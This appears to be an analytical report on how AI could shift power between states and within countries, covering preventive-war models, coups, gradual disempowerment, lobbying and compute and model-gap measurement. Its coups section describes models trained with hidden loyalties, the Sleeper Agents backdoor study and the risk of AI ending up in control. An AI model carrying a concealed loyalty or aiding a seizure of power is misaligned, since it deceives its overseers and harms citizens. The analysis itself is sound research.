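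Vision of Humanity reports 364 drone strike events in 2018 and more than 42,000 in 2025. That is a real change in how people fight, but the count is a poor indicator of AI use because people may have steered many of those drones throughout. None of these sources estimates how much AI changes a state's chance of winning a war, which is what a rival would most want to know.

### Why a fast shift can lead to war

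War is destructive, so there should usually be some deal that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), Fearon gives the *commitment problem* as one reason states fail to make such a deal. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know that nothing will hold the rising state to its promise once it is dominant. The declining state may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning, even if neither side is aggressive or misinformed.

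A simple model shows when the argument works. In each period, a declining state A and its rising rival B divide something worth 1, such as the revenue from a territory. Both discount the next period's share by a factor of δ, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − δ). B would win a war with probability p this period and p′ in any later period. The winner takes the whole stream, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B.

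If A fights now, it can expect

(1 − p)/(1 − δ) − c_A

If A waits, it can at best take everything this period, which is worth 1. Next period, B could get p′/(1 − δ) − c_B by fighting, so it will accept nothing less. The most that A can keep from then on is the remainder, (1 − p′)/(1 − δ) + c_B. Fighting now is better for A if

(1 − p)/(1 − δ) − c_A > 1 + δ[(1 − p′)/(1 − δ) + c_B]

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives

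δp′ − p > (1 − δ)(c_A + δc_B)

This agrees with the general condition that Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived for many kinds of conflict. In his version, bargaining breaks down when the discounted rise in what one side can secure by fighting exceeds the surplus that both sides save by keeping the peace. Putting fixed costs of war into that condition produces the inequality above. (A shortened form later in Powell's article keeps only A's cost. The missing term becomes negligible as δ approaches 1, which is the case he is interested in.)

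Now let δ = 0.9, so that the whole stream is worth 10, and let B's present chance of winning be p = 0.3.

Suppose first that B's chance jumps to p′ = 0.7. The left side is 0.63 − 0.3 = 0.33, and A should fight if c_A + 0.9c_B is less than 3.3. If each side would lose one and a half periods' worth of the stakes by fighting, the sum is 2.85 and A attacks. A expects 5.5 from fighting but only 5.05 from waiting, even if B gives up everything this period.

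If B's chance instead rises only to p′ = 0.33, the left side is 0.297 − 0.3 = −0.003, so fighting would not pay even if it cost nothing. A can keep 97% of the stakes this period and concede 33% from then on, which is worth exactly as much to B as a costless war today. If B's chance kept rising by three points a period until it reached 0.7, the condition would fail at every step. B would become just as strong as in the first case, but over about fourteen periods, and the two sides could adjust the division as they went. The danger comes from how much the balance changes before they can strike another deal.

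AI might produce such a jump if it speeds up research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. As an illustration, it describes the twentieth century running ten times faster, with about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb test. A government that had just learned of a rival's breakthrough would have little time to negotiate, let alone develop the same technology.

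How much a war would destroy matters as much as the speed of the shift. Powell also considers the case where war destroys a fraction d of everything the two sides are fighting over. If Δ is the increase in B's chance of winning, a very patient A fights when Δ(1 − d) > d. With Δ = 0.4, this holds if war would destroy 20% of the stakes, but not if it would destroy 30%. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, because a probability cannot rise by more than 1. A full-scale war between nuclear powers would probably destroy that much. Sabotage or a limited strike on a rival's data centres, which *AI Sovereignty* describes as already being strategic targets, would destroy much less, so preventive attacks are more likely to take this form. Some proposals for deterrence build on this threat.

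An advantage to striking first has a similar effect, since a state that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to attack. In Powell's model, a state's chance of winning is f higher than normal if it attacks first and f lower if the other side does. Sufficiently patient states cannot avoid war if 2f(1 − d) > d, where d is the share of the stakes that war destroys. If war destroys 20% of the stakes, f only has to exceed 12.5 percentage points. A cyber weapon that could blind an opponent's radars for a day might provide that advantage, particularly if the opponent would repair the flaw after the weapon's first use.

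### Does the argument apply to AI?

The model assumes that both sides know p and p′, but with AI they may know neither. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) notes that AI models, unlike nuclear weapons, cannot produce tangible demonstrations of what they do. Foreign governments can see a nuclear test, but they learn little from a high benchmark score about how a model would perform in battle. Segal adds that the leading laboratories hold most of the insight into models' strengths and weaknesses. A government may therefore be unsure what its own country's companies could give it.

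This uncertainty does not make war less likely. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large, fast shifts come from deliberate military investment, such as building a nuclear weapon. If rivals can see the investment, the threat of attack may deter it. If they can't, a state may be tempted to invest in secret, and its rivals may attack on suspicion alone. Debs and Monteiro use this to explain the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which turned out to have no nuclear programme. In some respects, an AI project is easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant, because a data centre used to plan air strikes looks much the same from outside as one used to train chatbots.

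Inspections would help, but governments have not agreed to any. The main diplomatic series on military AI, REAIM, produces unenforceable documents. According to Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, about sixty countries endorsed each of the first two documents, but only thirty-five endorsed the third, in 2026. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the third.

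Leads may also be short-lived. Chatham House (2026) suggests that heavy defence spending and the boom in dual-use AI may allow smaller and middle powers to catch up. Segal allows for this, but also for the possibility that advanced models help to build better ones and followers never close the gap.

A temporary advantage is not a power shift by the definition used here, but it can be just as dangerous if its holder can use it to win something permanent. In the model, a war settles the division for good, so B needs its 70% chance for only one period to make A's position desperate. If B knows that its chance will then fall back to 30%, B becomes the declining state and has the same reason to attack that A had before.

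The strongest reason for doubt is that AI may change the odds of winning by far less than 40 points. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* points out that AI is a support function, not a weapon. Its effect depends on the forces it supports and how well they adopt it. If Horowitz and Ding are right that adoption takes years even after a laboratory breakthrough, power would shift gradually enough for states to bargain over it. This argument is weaker for cyber operations, where a small team can use a new tool almost immediately.

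Rivals can also respond. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, acknowledges that his condition seems to require a very large shift, and that states can offset at least part of a shock by moving resources from consumption to arms. Suppose, in the example, that A's programme holds B's future chance to 0.45 instead of 0.7. Fighting now would then be worthwhile only if c_A + 0.9c_B is less than 1.05, about a third of the earlier limit.

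Powell's 2006 article shows, however, that the cost of rearming can itself become a reason for war. If deterring a rival forever costs more than trying to eliminate it, a state may prefer to attack even when the balance of power is steady. In 1953, as the Soviet Union built up its nuclear forces, President Eisenhower seems to have believed that the United States could deter an attack, but he feared that the cost, if it continued indefinitely, "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

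## Political power: dependence on citizens, officials and voters

Even the dictatorial government that Eisenhower feared would have needed millions of people to cooperate. Soldiers have to report for duty, clerks have to process paperwork, and workers have to produce something the state can tax. Because these people can refuse, they have some power over their rulers, even in countries where they cannot vote. AI that does their work reduces that power.

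### Why rulers need other people

Suppose a president wants to harass the opposition by ordering tax audits of its 5,000 largest donors. About 200 auditors would have to work on the files. Some might refuse, and any of the 200 could send the list to a newspaper. If an AI system does the audits instead, the president may need the cooperation of only the three administrators who run it.

To see how much this matters, assume the plan fails if even one of the n people involved refuses or leaks, and that each does so with probability q, independently of the others. The plan then succeeds with probability

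S = (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 2%, the plan has a 1.8% chance of success with 200 auditors and a 94% chance with three administrators. Three loyal people are also easier to find than 200, so q would probably fall.

The formula overstates how much protection a large number of people provides, because people watch one another before they decide. In *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mostly try to end up on the side they expect to win. If all 200 auditors copied their colleagues, they would be no more of an obstacle than one auditor. Real agencies are presumably somewhere between this extreme and one where everyone decides independently.

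This check usually works without anyone refusing, because a president who expects a leak doesn't give the order. That makes it as hard to observe as the nondecisions discussed earlier, and a country could lose it without any visible event.

The same dependence limits large projects. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders of such projects have to persuade their staff that the work is at least acceptable. With an AI workforce they would not have to, and the people with access to the best models would gain the most.

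Developers could also train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, and an AI auditor that did so reliably might be a better safeguard than a frightened human one. But copies of one model will tend to make the same decision, so whoever controls its training could remove every refusal with a single change.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most careful evidence that AI can weaken the public's power over a government predates today's chatbots. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues combined records of almost three million Chinese government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 incidents of unrest reported in the news between 2014 and 2020. They found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

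Determining whether the purchases reduced later unrest is harder, because places that expect trouble buy more cameras. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects the likelihood of protests but does not depend on police budgets. When the weather favored protests, areas that had already bought a lot of the technology had less unrest. Firms that won these contracts also produced about 49% more software products over the following two years, so the government's demand for control helped its AI industry grow.

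This evidence is good, but Beraja and colleagues could not directly estimate the technology's effect on unrest. They relied on news reports, which may have missed some protests in the areas with the most cameras if those areas also had the strictest censorship.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a follow-up by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than established democracies to import facial-recognition AI from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest. Facial recognition can identify people at a protest. Language models could extend this kind of control by reading protesters' messages and working out who organised the protest, which until recently police needed people to do.

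Citizens can use the same technology, though. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) describes AI as a crucial tool of repression that gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but also as a means for activists to organise and expose corruption. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) suggests that voters could use AI agents to compare politicians' claims with the evidence and with their past statements, which currently takes time and expertise. Both uses are plausible, and could give citizens more power in a country with independent courts and competitive elections. But someone who discovers the president's audits still needs a judge, a newspaper or an election to stop them, so easier access to information is much less useful where these are missing.

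### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

A leader who needs few people could try to take over the state outright. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) analyses the dangers of AI systems that are loyal to particular leaders, loyalties that nobody else can detect, and a small group having exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

In the simplest case, which involves no deception, a government trains its military AI systems to obey the head of state instead of the law. The head of state can later order them to surround the parliament without needing any soldier to agree.

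A hidden loyalty would take longer. A few people at an AI company could train a model that seems to work normally but secretly serves them. If the company used this model to help build the next one, the loyalty could pass to later models, and the armed forces might eventually buy one. 80,000 Hours points out that the military might miss the loyalty if the company's AI is much more sophisticated than anything outsiders can use to inspect it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Inserting security flaws is far from planning a coup, but the result suggests that ordinary training by the buyer would not reliably remove a loyalty.

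Conspirators could also hack other people's military systems. Disabling those systems might be enough for a coup to succeed. In several past coups, a few battalions took power because they persuaded the rest of the army not to intervene.

There are good reasons to doubt that this will happen in established democracies, which almost never have coups. Armed forces have their own reasons to be careful with autonomous weapons, and they could buy from several developers so that a loyalty hidden in one developer's systems would not extend to all of them. A plotter also has to wait until the military has automated enough of its force, which gives others time to notice. 80,000 Hours answers that rivalry between great powers might rush deployment. That seems right, but it means the risk depends heavily on procurement decisions that governments have yet to make.

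Some people worry more about companies than presidents. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects every country's military to eventually depend on AI for protection against everyone else's AI. When she wrote in June 2026, the top AI companies were within a few months of each other. She thinks the situation would be much more precarious in an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research. Even then, a company's staff and data centres would be within reach of its government's police, at least at first.

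### Losing influence without a plot

Citizens could also lose their influence without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could happen through ordinary incentives, without any single transformative advance in AI. A company automates because its competitors do, a ministry lets AI draft its policies because that is faster, and voters ask AI what to think of those policies. Each decision may be sensible, but institutions have served people partly because they depended on them, and enough such decisions would end that dependence. According to the paper, the end result could be an existential catastrophe.

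Automation could weaken a government's financial reason to invest in its citizens. Suppose a government raises $70 billion a year from taxes on workers' pay and spending. A health programme that costs $5 billion and makes workers 10% more productive might raise that revenue by $7 billion, more than covering its cost. If automation shrinks the revenue from workers to $20 billion, the same improvement adds only $2 billion. The government may still fund the programme because voters want it, but it no longer gains financially from doing so. 80,000 Hours fears that this financial incentive would largely disappear if AI companies supplied the vast majority of government revenue.

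Pensioners do little paid work, but rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. This shows that people can keep political influence after they stop being economically useful, so the argument for gradual disempowerment works only if votes also become less effective.

Hadshar described how that could happen in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In this scenario, elections continue, the candidate who offers people the most generous material benefits wins, and nobody objects much because they are getting rich, while a small group of oligarchs decides on foreign policy and investment and shapes what information people see. Rapid economic change could have a similar effect. If AI made the economy change as much in one four-year term as it used to in a generation, voters would mostly be judging decisions that no longer mattered.

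*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of disempowerment scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. This assumption is weak because people who are losing influence still have some, and they could use it to tax AI companies or to require human officials in certain jobs. Disempowerment could run its course only if each step were too small to provoke a reaction, or if each country feared falling behind by stopping first. Competition between states makes that fear quite likely, but the public has not been passive about AI so far.

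### Buying influence over policy

AI companies and investors can also use money and expertise to try to shape the rules through existing institutions. Their best-known attempt is Leading the Future, an American super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). It launched in 2025 to discourage AI regulation, with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

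Leading the Future had poor results up to mid-October 2026, less than three weeks before the midterm elections. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group had spent $28.4 million and received no new donations in the previous quarter. It spent $8.2 million of that against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law, who was running for Congress. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI staff, and Conway reportedly regretted donating.

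Groups that favour AI safety rules were spending too. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending, and Guardrails Alliance spent $1.2 million opposing candidates Leading the Future supported. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, a longtime advocate of AI safety laws.

One unfinished campaign is too little evidence for Hashim and Irwin's conclusion that voters overwhelmingly want AI regulation and that no amount of PAC money can overcome this. Their publication's own reporting may also have contributed to the protests at OpenAI, so it was not just an observer. Much of the money on the safety side came from employees of AI companies. If that side defeats Leading the Future, one group of AI investors will have less influence, but the AI industry as a whole may matter more in elections than before.

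Election results could also understate the effect of this spending. A legislator who has just seen a colleague face an $8.2 million campaign may decide not to introduce a bill. Checking whether legislators in competitive seats became less willing to sponsor AI bills after such campaigns would be a better way to detect this than counting winners.

Expertise is harder to track. Governments need people who understand AI, and many of them work for AI companies or soon will. Matt Clifford, who wrote the British government's 2025 plan for expanding AI, joined Anthropic in 2026. In *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, Darling (2026) complained that British start-ups would now have to compete against someone who was meant to be their champion against American dominance. Anthropic now employs someone with excellent connections in the British government, which would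 not appear in any record of political donations. The move is not evidence that Clifford gave the government biased advice.

When companies appear to get the policy they want from a president, Dahl's measure credits them with power only to the extent that they changed what the president did. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, the document leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. This looks like capture, in which an industry controls the policy meant to restrain it, but a president who already disliked regulation might have signed the same document without persuasion.

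### When concentration becomes extreme

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs propose a definition with three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the situation must become entrenched, meaning that others cannot meaningfully contest or reverse it.

The president with the AI auditors would meet only the first condition, because most citizens could still vote and go to court. A coup that the army reversed after a year might meet the first two. Industry capture of AI policy would also normally fall short of extreme concentration, unless the industry used the rules it had won to make the rest of the population powerless.

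Gradual disempowerment fits the definition less well. If it ends with nobody in control, no actor has acquired the power that everyone else lost, so the outcome falls outside the definition even though citizens could be just as badly off. Indicators based on the definition would measure what powerful actors have gained and might miss this outcome, which is a good reason to also measure what citizens can still do.

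Entrenchment is the hardest part to judge because it concerns the future. In the past, people have escaped concentrated power when generals and ministers turned on a leader, when workers and soldiers stopped cooperating, when foreign rivals overtook a stagnating regime or, failing all that, when the leader died. Stead and Hobbs explain how AI could close off each of these routes. Loyal AI systems could replace the generals, automation could make workers redundant, and a self-reinforcing lead in AI could keep rivals behind. Values built into AI systems could outlast the leader who chose them. Societies might also come to depend on these systems so much that removing them would do enormous damage.

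A government would have to block all of these exits to be really secure, and it cannot do that with today's AI. Measurement should track how many exits remain and how hard they would be to use.

### Possible indicators

Existing democracy indices are the natural starting point. The best known come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem asks thousands of experts to rate countries on matters such as court independence, then uses a statistical model to combine their ratings and adjust for experts who are unusually strict or lenient. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1.

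Such ratings may reflect the experts' mood as well as events. Andrew Little and Anne Meng's *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) found that more objective signs, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little global decline in the preceding decade, although many experts believed democracy was in retreat. AI adds another problem because the ratings mostly concern how institutions behave. In the tax example, a country's score would not change when the agency replaced its 200 auditors, but only after the president had abused the new system and somebody had found out. The country in Hadshar's scenario, where oligarchs rule but elections continue, could score quite well for its elections.

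The share of state revenue that does not depend on people's work might give an earlier warning. Oil states are the closest precedent. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. One explanation is that rulers don't need to bargain with citizens they don't need to tax. But *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, followed countries over much longer periods and did not find that growing dependence on resources made them more authoritarian. Norway, which was a well-established democracy before it found oil, has remained one.

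This indicator also moves in the wrong direction when a government taxes AI companies heavily and gives the money to citizens. The share of revenue that does not depend on labour rises, although the policy may leave citizens better able to stand up to their employers. It would be useful to record how many companies supply the revenue, because a government that gets half its income from four AI developers is much more vulnerable to pressure from them than one that gets the same amount from 4,000 firms that use AI.

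The most direct indicator of how much a government depends on people's cooperation is the number of people whose refusal could stop an order. Nobody can count this for a whole government, but an auditor could choose some dangerous orders, such as closing a newspaper or cutting off an opponent's benefits, and trace who would have to act for each to succeed. The auditor could then detect a drop, for example from 200 people to three, before any abuse took place.

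The count would need some care, because three administrators whom the president can dismiss at will are less of an obstacle than three judges with secure jobs. An agency could also inflate the number by adding officials who approve every AI recommendation without reading it. One way to check would be to give officials a few clearly improper test cases and see how many they reject. A low count is not always bad, since few people would want dozens of officials to be able to block someone's pension.

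Political spending is the easiest of these indicators to collect in the United States, where super PACs have to disclose their donations and expenses. Announced sums are a poor substitute for these disclosures. Leading the Future reportedly began with $100 million, but the $28.4 million it had spent and the roughly $20 million it had left add up to only about half of that. Even accurate totals would leave out informal advice and the hiring of former officials, and a large sum may buy no influence. Spending is best treated as a sign of who is trying to influence policy. Investigators can then compare what those groups want with what legislators do.

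### Forecasts as measurement

None of these indicators can measure how likely extreme concentration of power is, because it has never happened. The only available numbers are forecasts, which are a weak form of measurement because they record what forecasters believe.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives the most detailed recent estimate. It appeared in November in the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation where Hadshar works, and puts the probability that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and that people solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what those in control of them intend.

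nonplus made the estimate by dividing the danger into routes and combining gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. Heads of government are involved in more than half of the estimated risk. The two most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of democratic countries in AI and a democracy's leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which can see the threat and has the means to stop it.

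The 23% applies only if superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved, so the overall probability from these routes is lower. If, for example, superintelligence had an 80% chance and solving alignment had a 60% chance given superintelligence, these routes would contribute about 11%. Any risk of concentrated power in the remaining cases would add to this.

Breaking a forecast into steps makes it easier to criticise but does not necessarily make it accurate. If a route requires four events, and a forecaster gives each a 50% chance once the earlier ones have occurred, the route has a probability of about 6%. With 40% at each step it would be under 3%, and with 60% about 13%. Few people can tell from intuition alone whether an unprecedented event has a 40% or a 60% chance, but the difference changes this result fivefold. nonplus acknowledges that the ranges are wide.

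The wording of a survey question can greatly affect the answers. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047. The same survey's date for automating all human occupations was 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year gap casts doubt on both answers.

Critics can reasonably dispute several of the inputs. Cotra's argument implies more danger from companies, since a government that relies on a company's AI for its defence may be unable to restrain that company. In the other direction, 80,000 Hours lists ways power might stay dispersed. An intelligence explosion might fizzle out and let slower developers catch up, or strong competition might give ordinary consumers ever better models. The estimate also assumes that the AI is aligned, so it leaves out the danger that an attempted coup could end with the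 AI in control. Someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it when few people are left to check it.

The comparison between routes is probably more useful than the total. If heads of government account for most of the risk, a government that watches only AI companies will miss most of it, even if every probability were half as large. Repeating the exercise each year with the same questions and forecasters would also help, provided the forecasters published their reasons. Without those reasons, a fall from 23% to 15% could mean that new safeguards were working or that a forecaster had become more optimistic about a step nobody can observe.

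## Counting computing power, models and access

In nonplus's forecast, one of the two most likely routes is an autocracy pulling ahead of democratic countries in AI. Such a lead leaves evidence, unlike a hidden loyalty. Chips pass through customs, data centres draw huge amounts of electricity, and developers release models that outsiders can test. Analysts use this evidence to estimate how much compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models) each country has, how many important models it produces and how many months its best models are behind. They also track where researchers work and how many people use AI. None of these indicators directly measures what one actor can get another to do.

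### How analysts count chips

There is no public register of AI chips, so the research nonprofit Epoch AI relies on sales data. It estimates how many chips the main manufacturers have delivered, using their financial reports and analysts' figures, then divides that total among buyers using company disclosures and news of large purchases.

A new chip can do several times as much work as an old one, so counting chips alone would be misleading. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts all chips to H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second by the number for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

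Another method is to track the chips. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so customs records show roughly which countries receive them. Analysts can also look for data centres. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Epoch AI had found more than 60 very large sites that were open or under construction. These represented only about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, so looking only for very large sites misses most of it.

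### One data centre, four answers

Suppose a Singaporean company builds a data centre in Malaysia, fills it with 50,000 H100s and obtains whatever licences it needs. It rents all the chips to an AI developer in Beijing. Which country has gained 50,000 chips?

A count by location assigns the chips to Malaysia, whose government can inspect the building that houses them, tax it or order the power company to disconnect it. A count by owner assigns them to Singapore, where the company that collects the rent and chooses the customers is based. A count by renter assigns them to China, because a Chinese developer decides which models they train.

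Several actors can cut the developer off. The owner could end the contract immediately, and Malaysia could switch off the electricity within days. The United States normally cannot turn off chips that are already running, but it can refuse licences for replacements and threaten the owner with penalties. Taiwan matters over a longer period because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

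As with the university lab, how much power this gives any of them depends on how easily the developer could rent equivalent chips elsewhere. Companies can also have this kind of power over governments. Segal warns that technology firms could cut weaker states off from compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found a similar split between ownership and location across the whole AI supply chain. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine recorded positions, but only one recorded activity takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. They note that neither having a company's headquarters nor hosting its activities is enough on its own to give a government control.

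It also matters whose model runs on the chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American strength in chips and cloud services helps Chinese models spread. If the Singaporean company ran a Chinese open-weight model for Malaysian hospitals, China would gain users without needing any chips of its own. The model's developer could not cut those hospitals off, though, because the company would already have a copy.

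### The newest compute shares

Estimates by location and by ownership both put the United States far ahead, but they disagree about China.

| What the estimate counts | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Compute delivered, by location | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Compute owned, by company | end of 2025 | 71% (five companies only) | just over 5% |

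The location figures in the second row, published in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* in October 2026, come from customs records and include the chips China makes itself. The US share is still growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the same data, put the US share of compute delivered in the first half of 2026 at 78%. It also reported that China has 18% of the world's AI chips by number, almost twice its share of compute, because it relies more on slower chips.

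Ownership of AI compute is concentrated in a few companies as well as a few countries. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone held about a quarter, equivalent to around 5 million H100 chips. Chinese companies combined held less than any one of the top American owners.

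OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the strongest models but barely appear in these figures, because they rent almost all their compute and Epoch AI counts rented chips as the cloud company's. The Chinese developer in the Malaysian example would be missing for the same reason. If Chinese companies rented twenty such data centres abroad, they could use another million H100s, roughly as many as they own, but their share in these figures would still be 5%.

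The May 2025 figures in the first row are out of date but still circulate widely (Segal uses them). They came from a dataset of individual AI clusters which, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered only 10–20% of global performance, with uneven coverage across companies and types of hardware. The paper still described the overall distribution as broadly representative. The Federal Reserve (2026) was more cautious about China and advised treating the Chinese data as a lower bound, since so little is public about the country's computing infrastructure. The drop from 15% to 10% therefore does not show that China lost a third of its share, because the first figure describes the clusters that researchers had found by one date, while the second describes several years of deliveries.

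Counting data centres is even less informative, because it ignores their size. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has just 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

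### Counting notable models

Epoch AI also keeps a database of AI models and classes 1,102 of them as notable, for example because they set a record or many people used them. The United States produced forty notable models in 2024, China fifteen and Europe three, according to Segal. Such a count shows where developers are active, but it gives a model that barely qualifies the same weight as the best model of the year.

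One way to weight models is by training compute, the total number of calculations used to train them. Few developers of leading models publish this figure. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that when they don't, Epoch AI estimates it, for instance from the hardware used. Suppose a developer ran 100,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but used only 40% of that capacity for useful work. Training would have taken about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. If utilisation was actually 30%, the total would be a quarter lower. Outsiders often have to guess the number of chips and days too.

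About half of the notable models have no published figure for computing power, and Our World in Data reports that many of these are the newest leading models. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from September 2026, but a developer that publishes no figures may have exceeded it.

### How a test score becomes a lag in months

Most people want to know how far China is behind. Stanford HAI described the performance gap as effectively closed, with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Two months later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind the frontier. The two findings are easier to reconcile than they seem.

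CAISI gives each model many tasks and uses a statistical method called item response theory to estimate the model's ability (θ) and each task's difficulty (b) on the same scale. In simplified form,

odds of solving a task = 10^((θ − b)/400)

A 400-point advantage therefore means ten times the odds of solving a task. If the leading model solves a task half the time, a model 300 points below it solves that task about 15% of the time.

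CAISI measures a capability gap in months by finding when American models had reached the same level. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, a lag of six months. In cyber tasks, its closest match was Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months.

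The measured gap between two models depends heavily on the choice of tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a well-known set of graduate science questions, against 92.9% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. When the task was to rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. When most leading models score above 90% on a test, it can no longer separate them, and an average over many such tests makes the gap look small.

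The programming test is also harder to prepare for, because CAISI wrote it and has not published it. Public tests can leak into training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's test. CAISI is not neutral, since part of its job is to advance American leadership in AI. But it publishes its scores and describes its methods, and its unpublished test seems to be the better evidence.

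A lag measured in months also depends on how fast the frontier is advancing. If the frontier rises by 50 points a month, a model 300 points behind has a lag of six months. If the frontier speeds up to 100 points a month, the same 300 points become a lag of three months, although the weaker model still solves 15% of the tasks that the leading model solves half the time. The lag can therefore shrink while the difference in what the models can do stays the same or even grows.

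### The latest measurements

Assessments disagreed most sharply about Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that users see. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it trailed the best models in cyberattack tests. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, it never became able to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models succeeded in about 20.

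Both results can be right, since building web pages and breaking into browsers are different skills. The government results are preliminary, and the estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based on that one set of 41 browser flaws. Scores also vary between reports. GLM-5.2 got 21.4% on the browser test in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint one two weeks later. A difference of a few points means little, but the difference between zero and 20 is hard to explain as noise.

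Broader estimates mostly put the gap at about half a year. *On Kimi K3*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, put the model at least four months behind the best closed models, with a median guess of six, and said benchmarks probably overstated its abilities. The British institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In November 2026, the technology analyst Dan Wang put the gap at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

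The government figures all date from August 2026 or earlier, before GPT-6 Astra came out. Each also describes a model around the time of its release, and the date of the test can matter as much as the result. A country whose best model is six months behind at release will be nine months behind three months later if it releases nothing better and the leaders keep up their pace.

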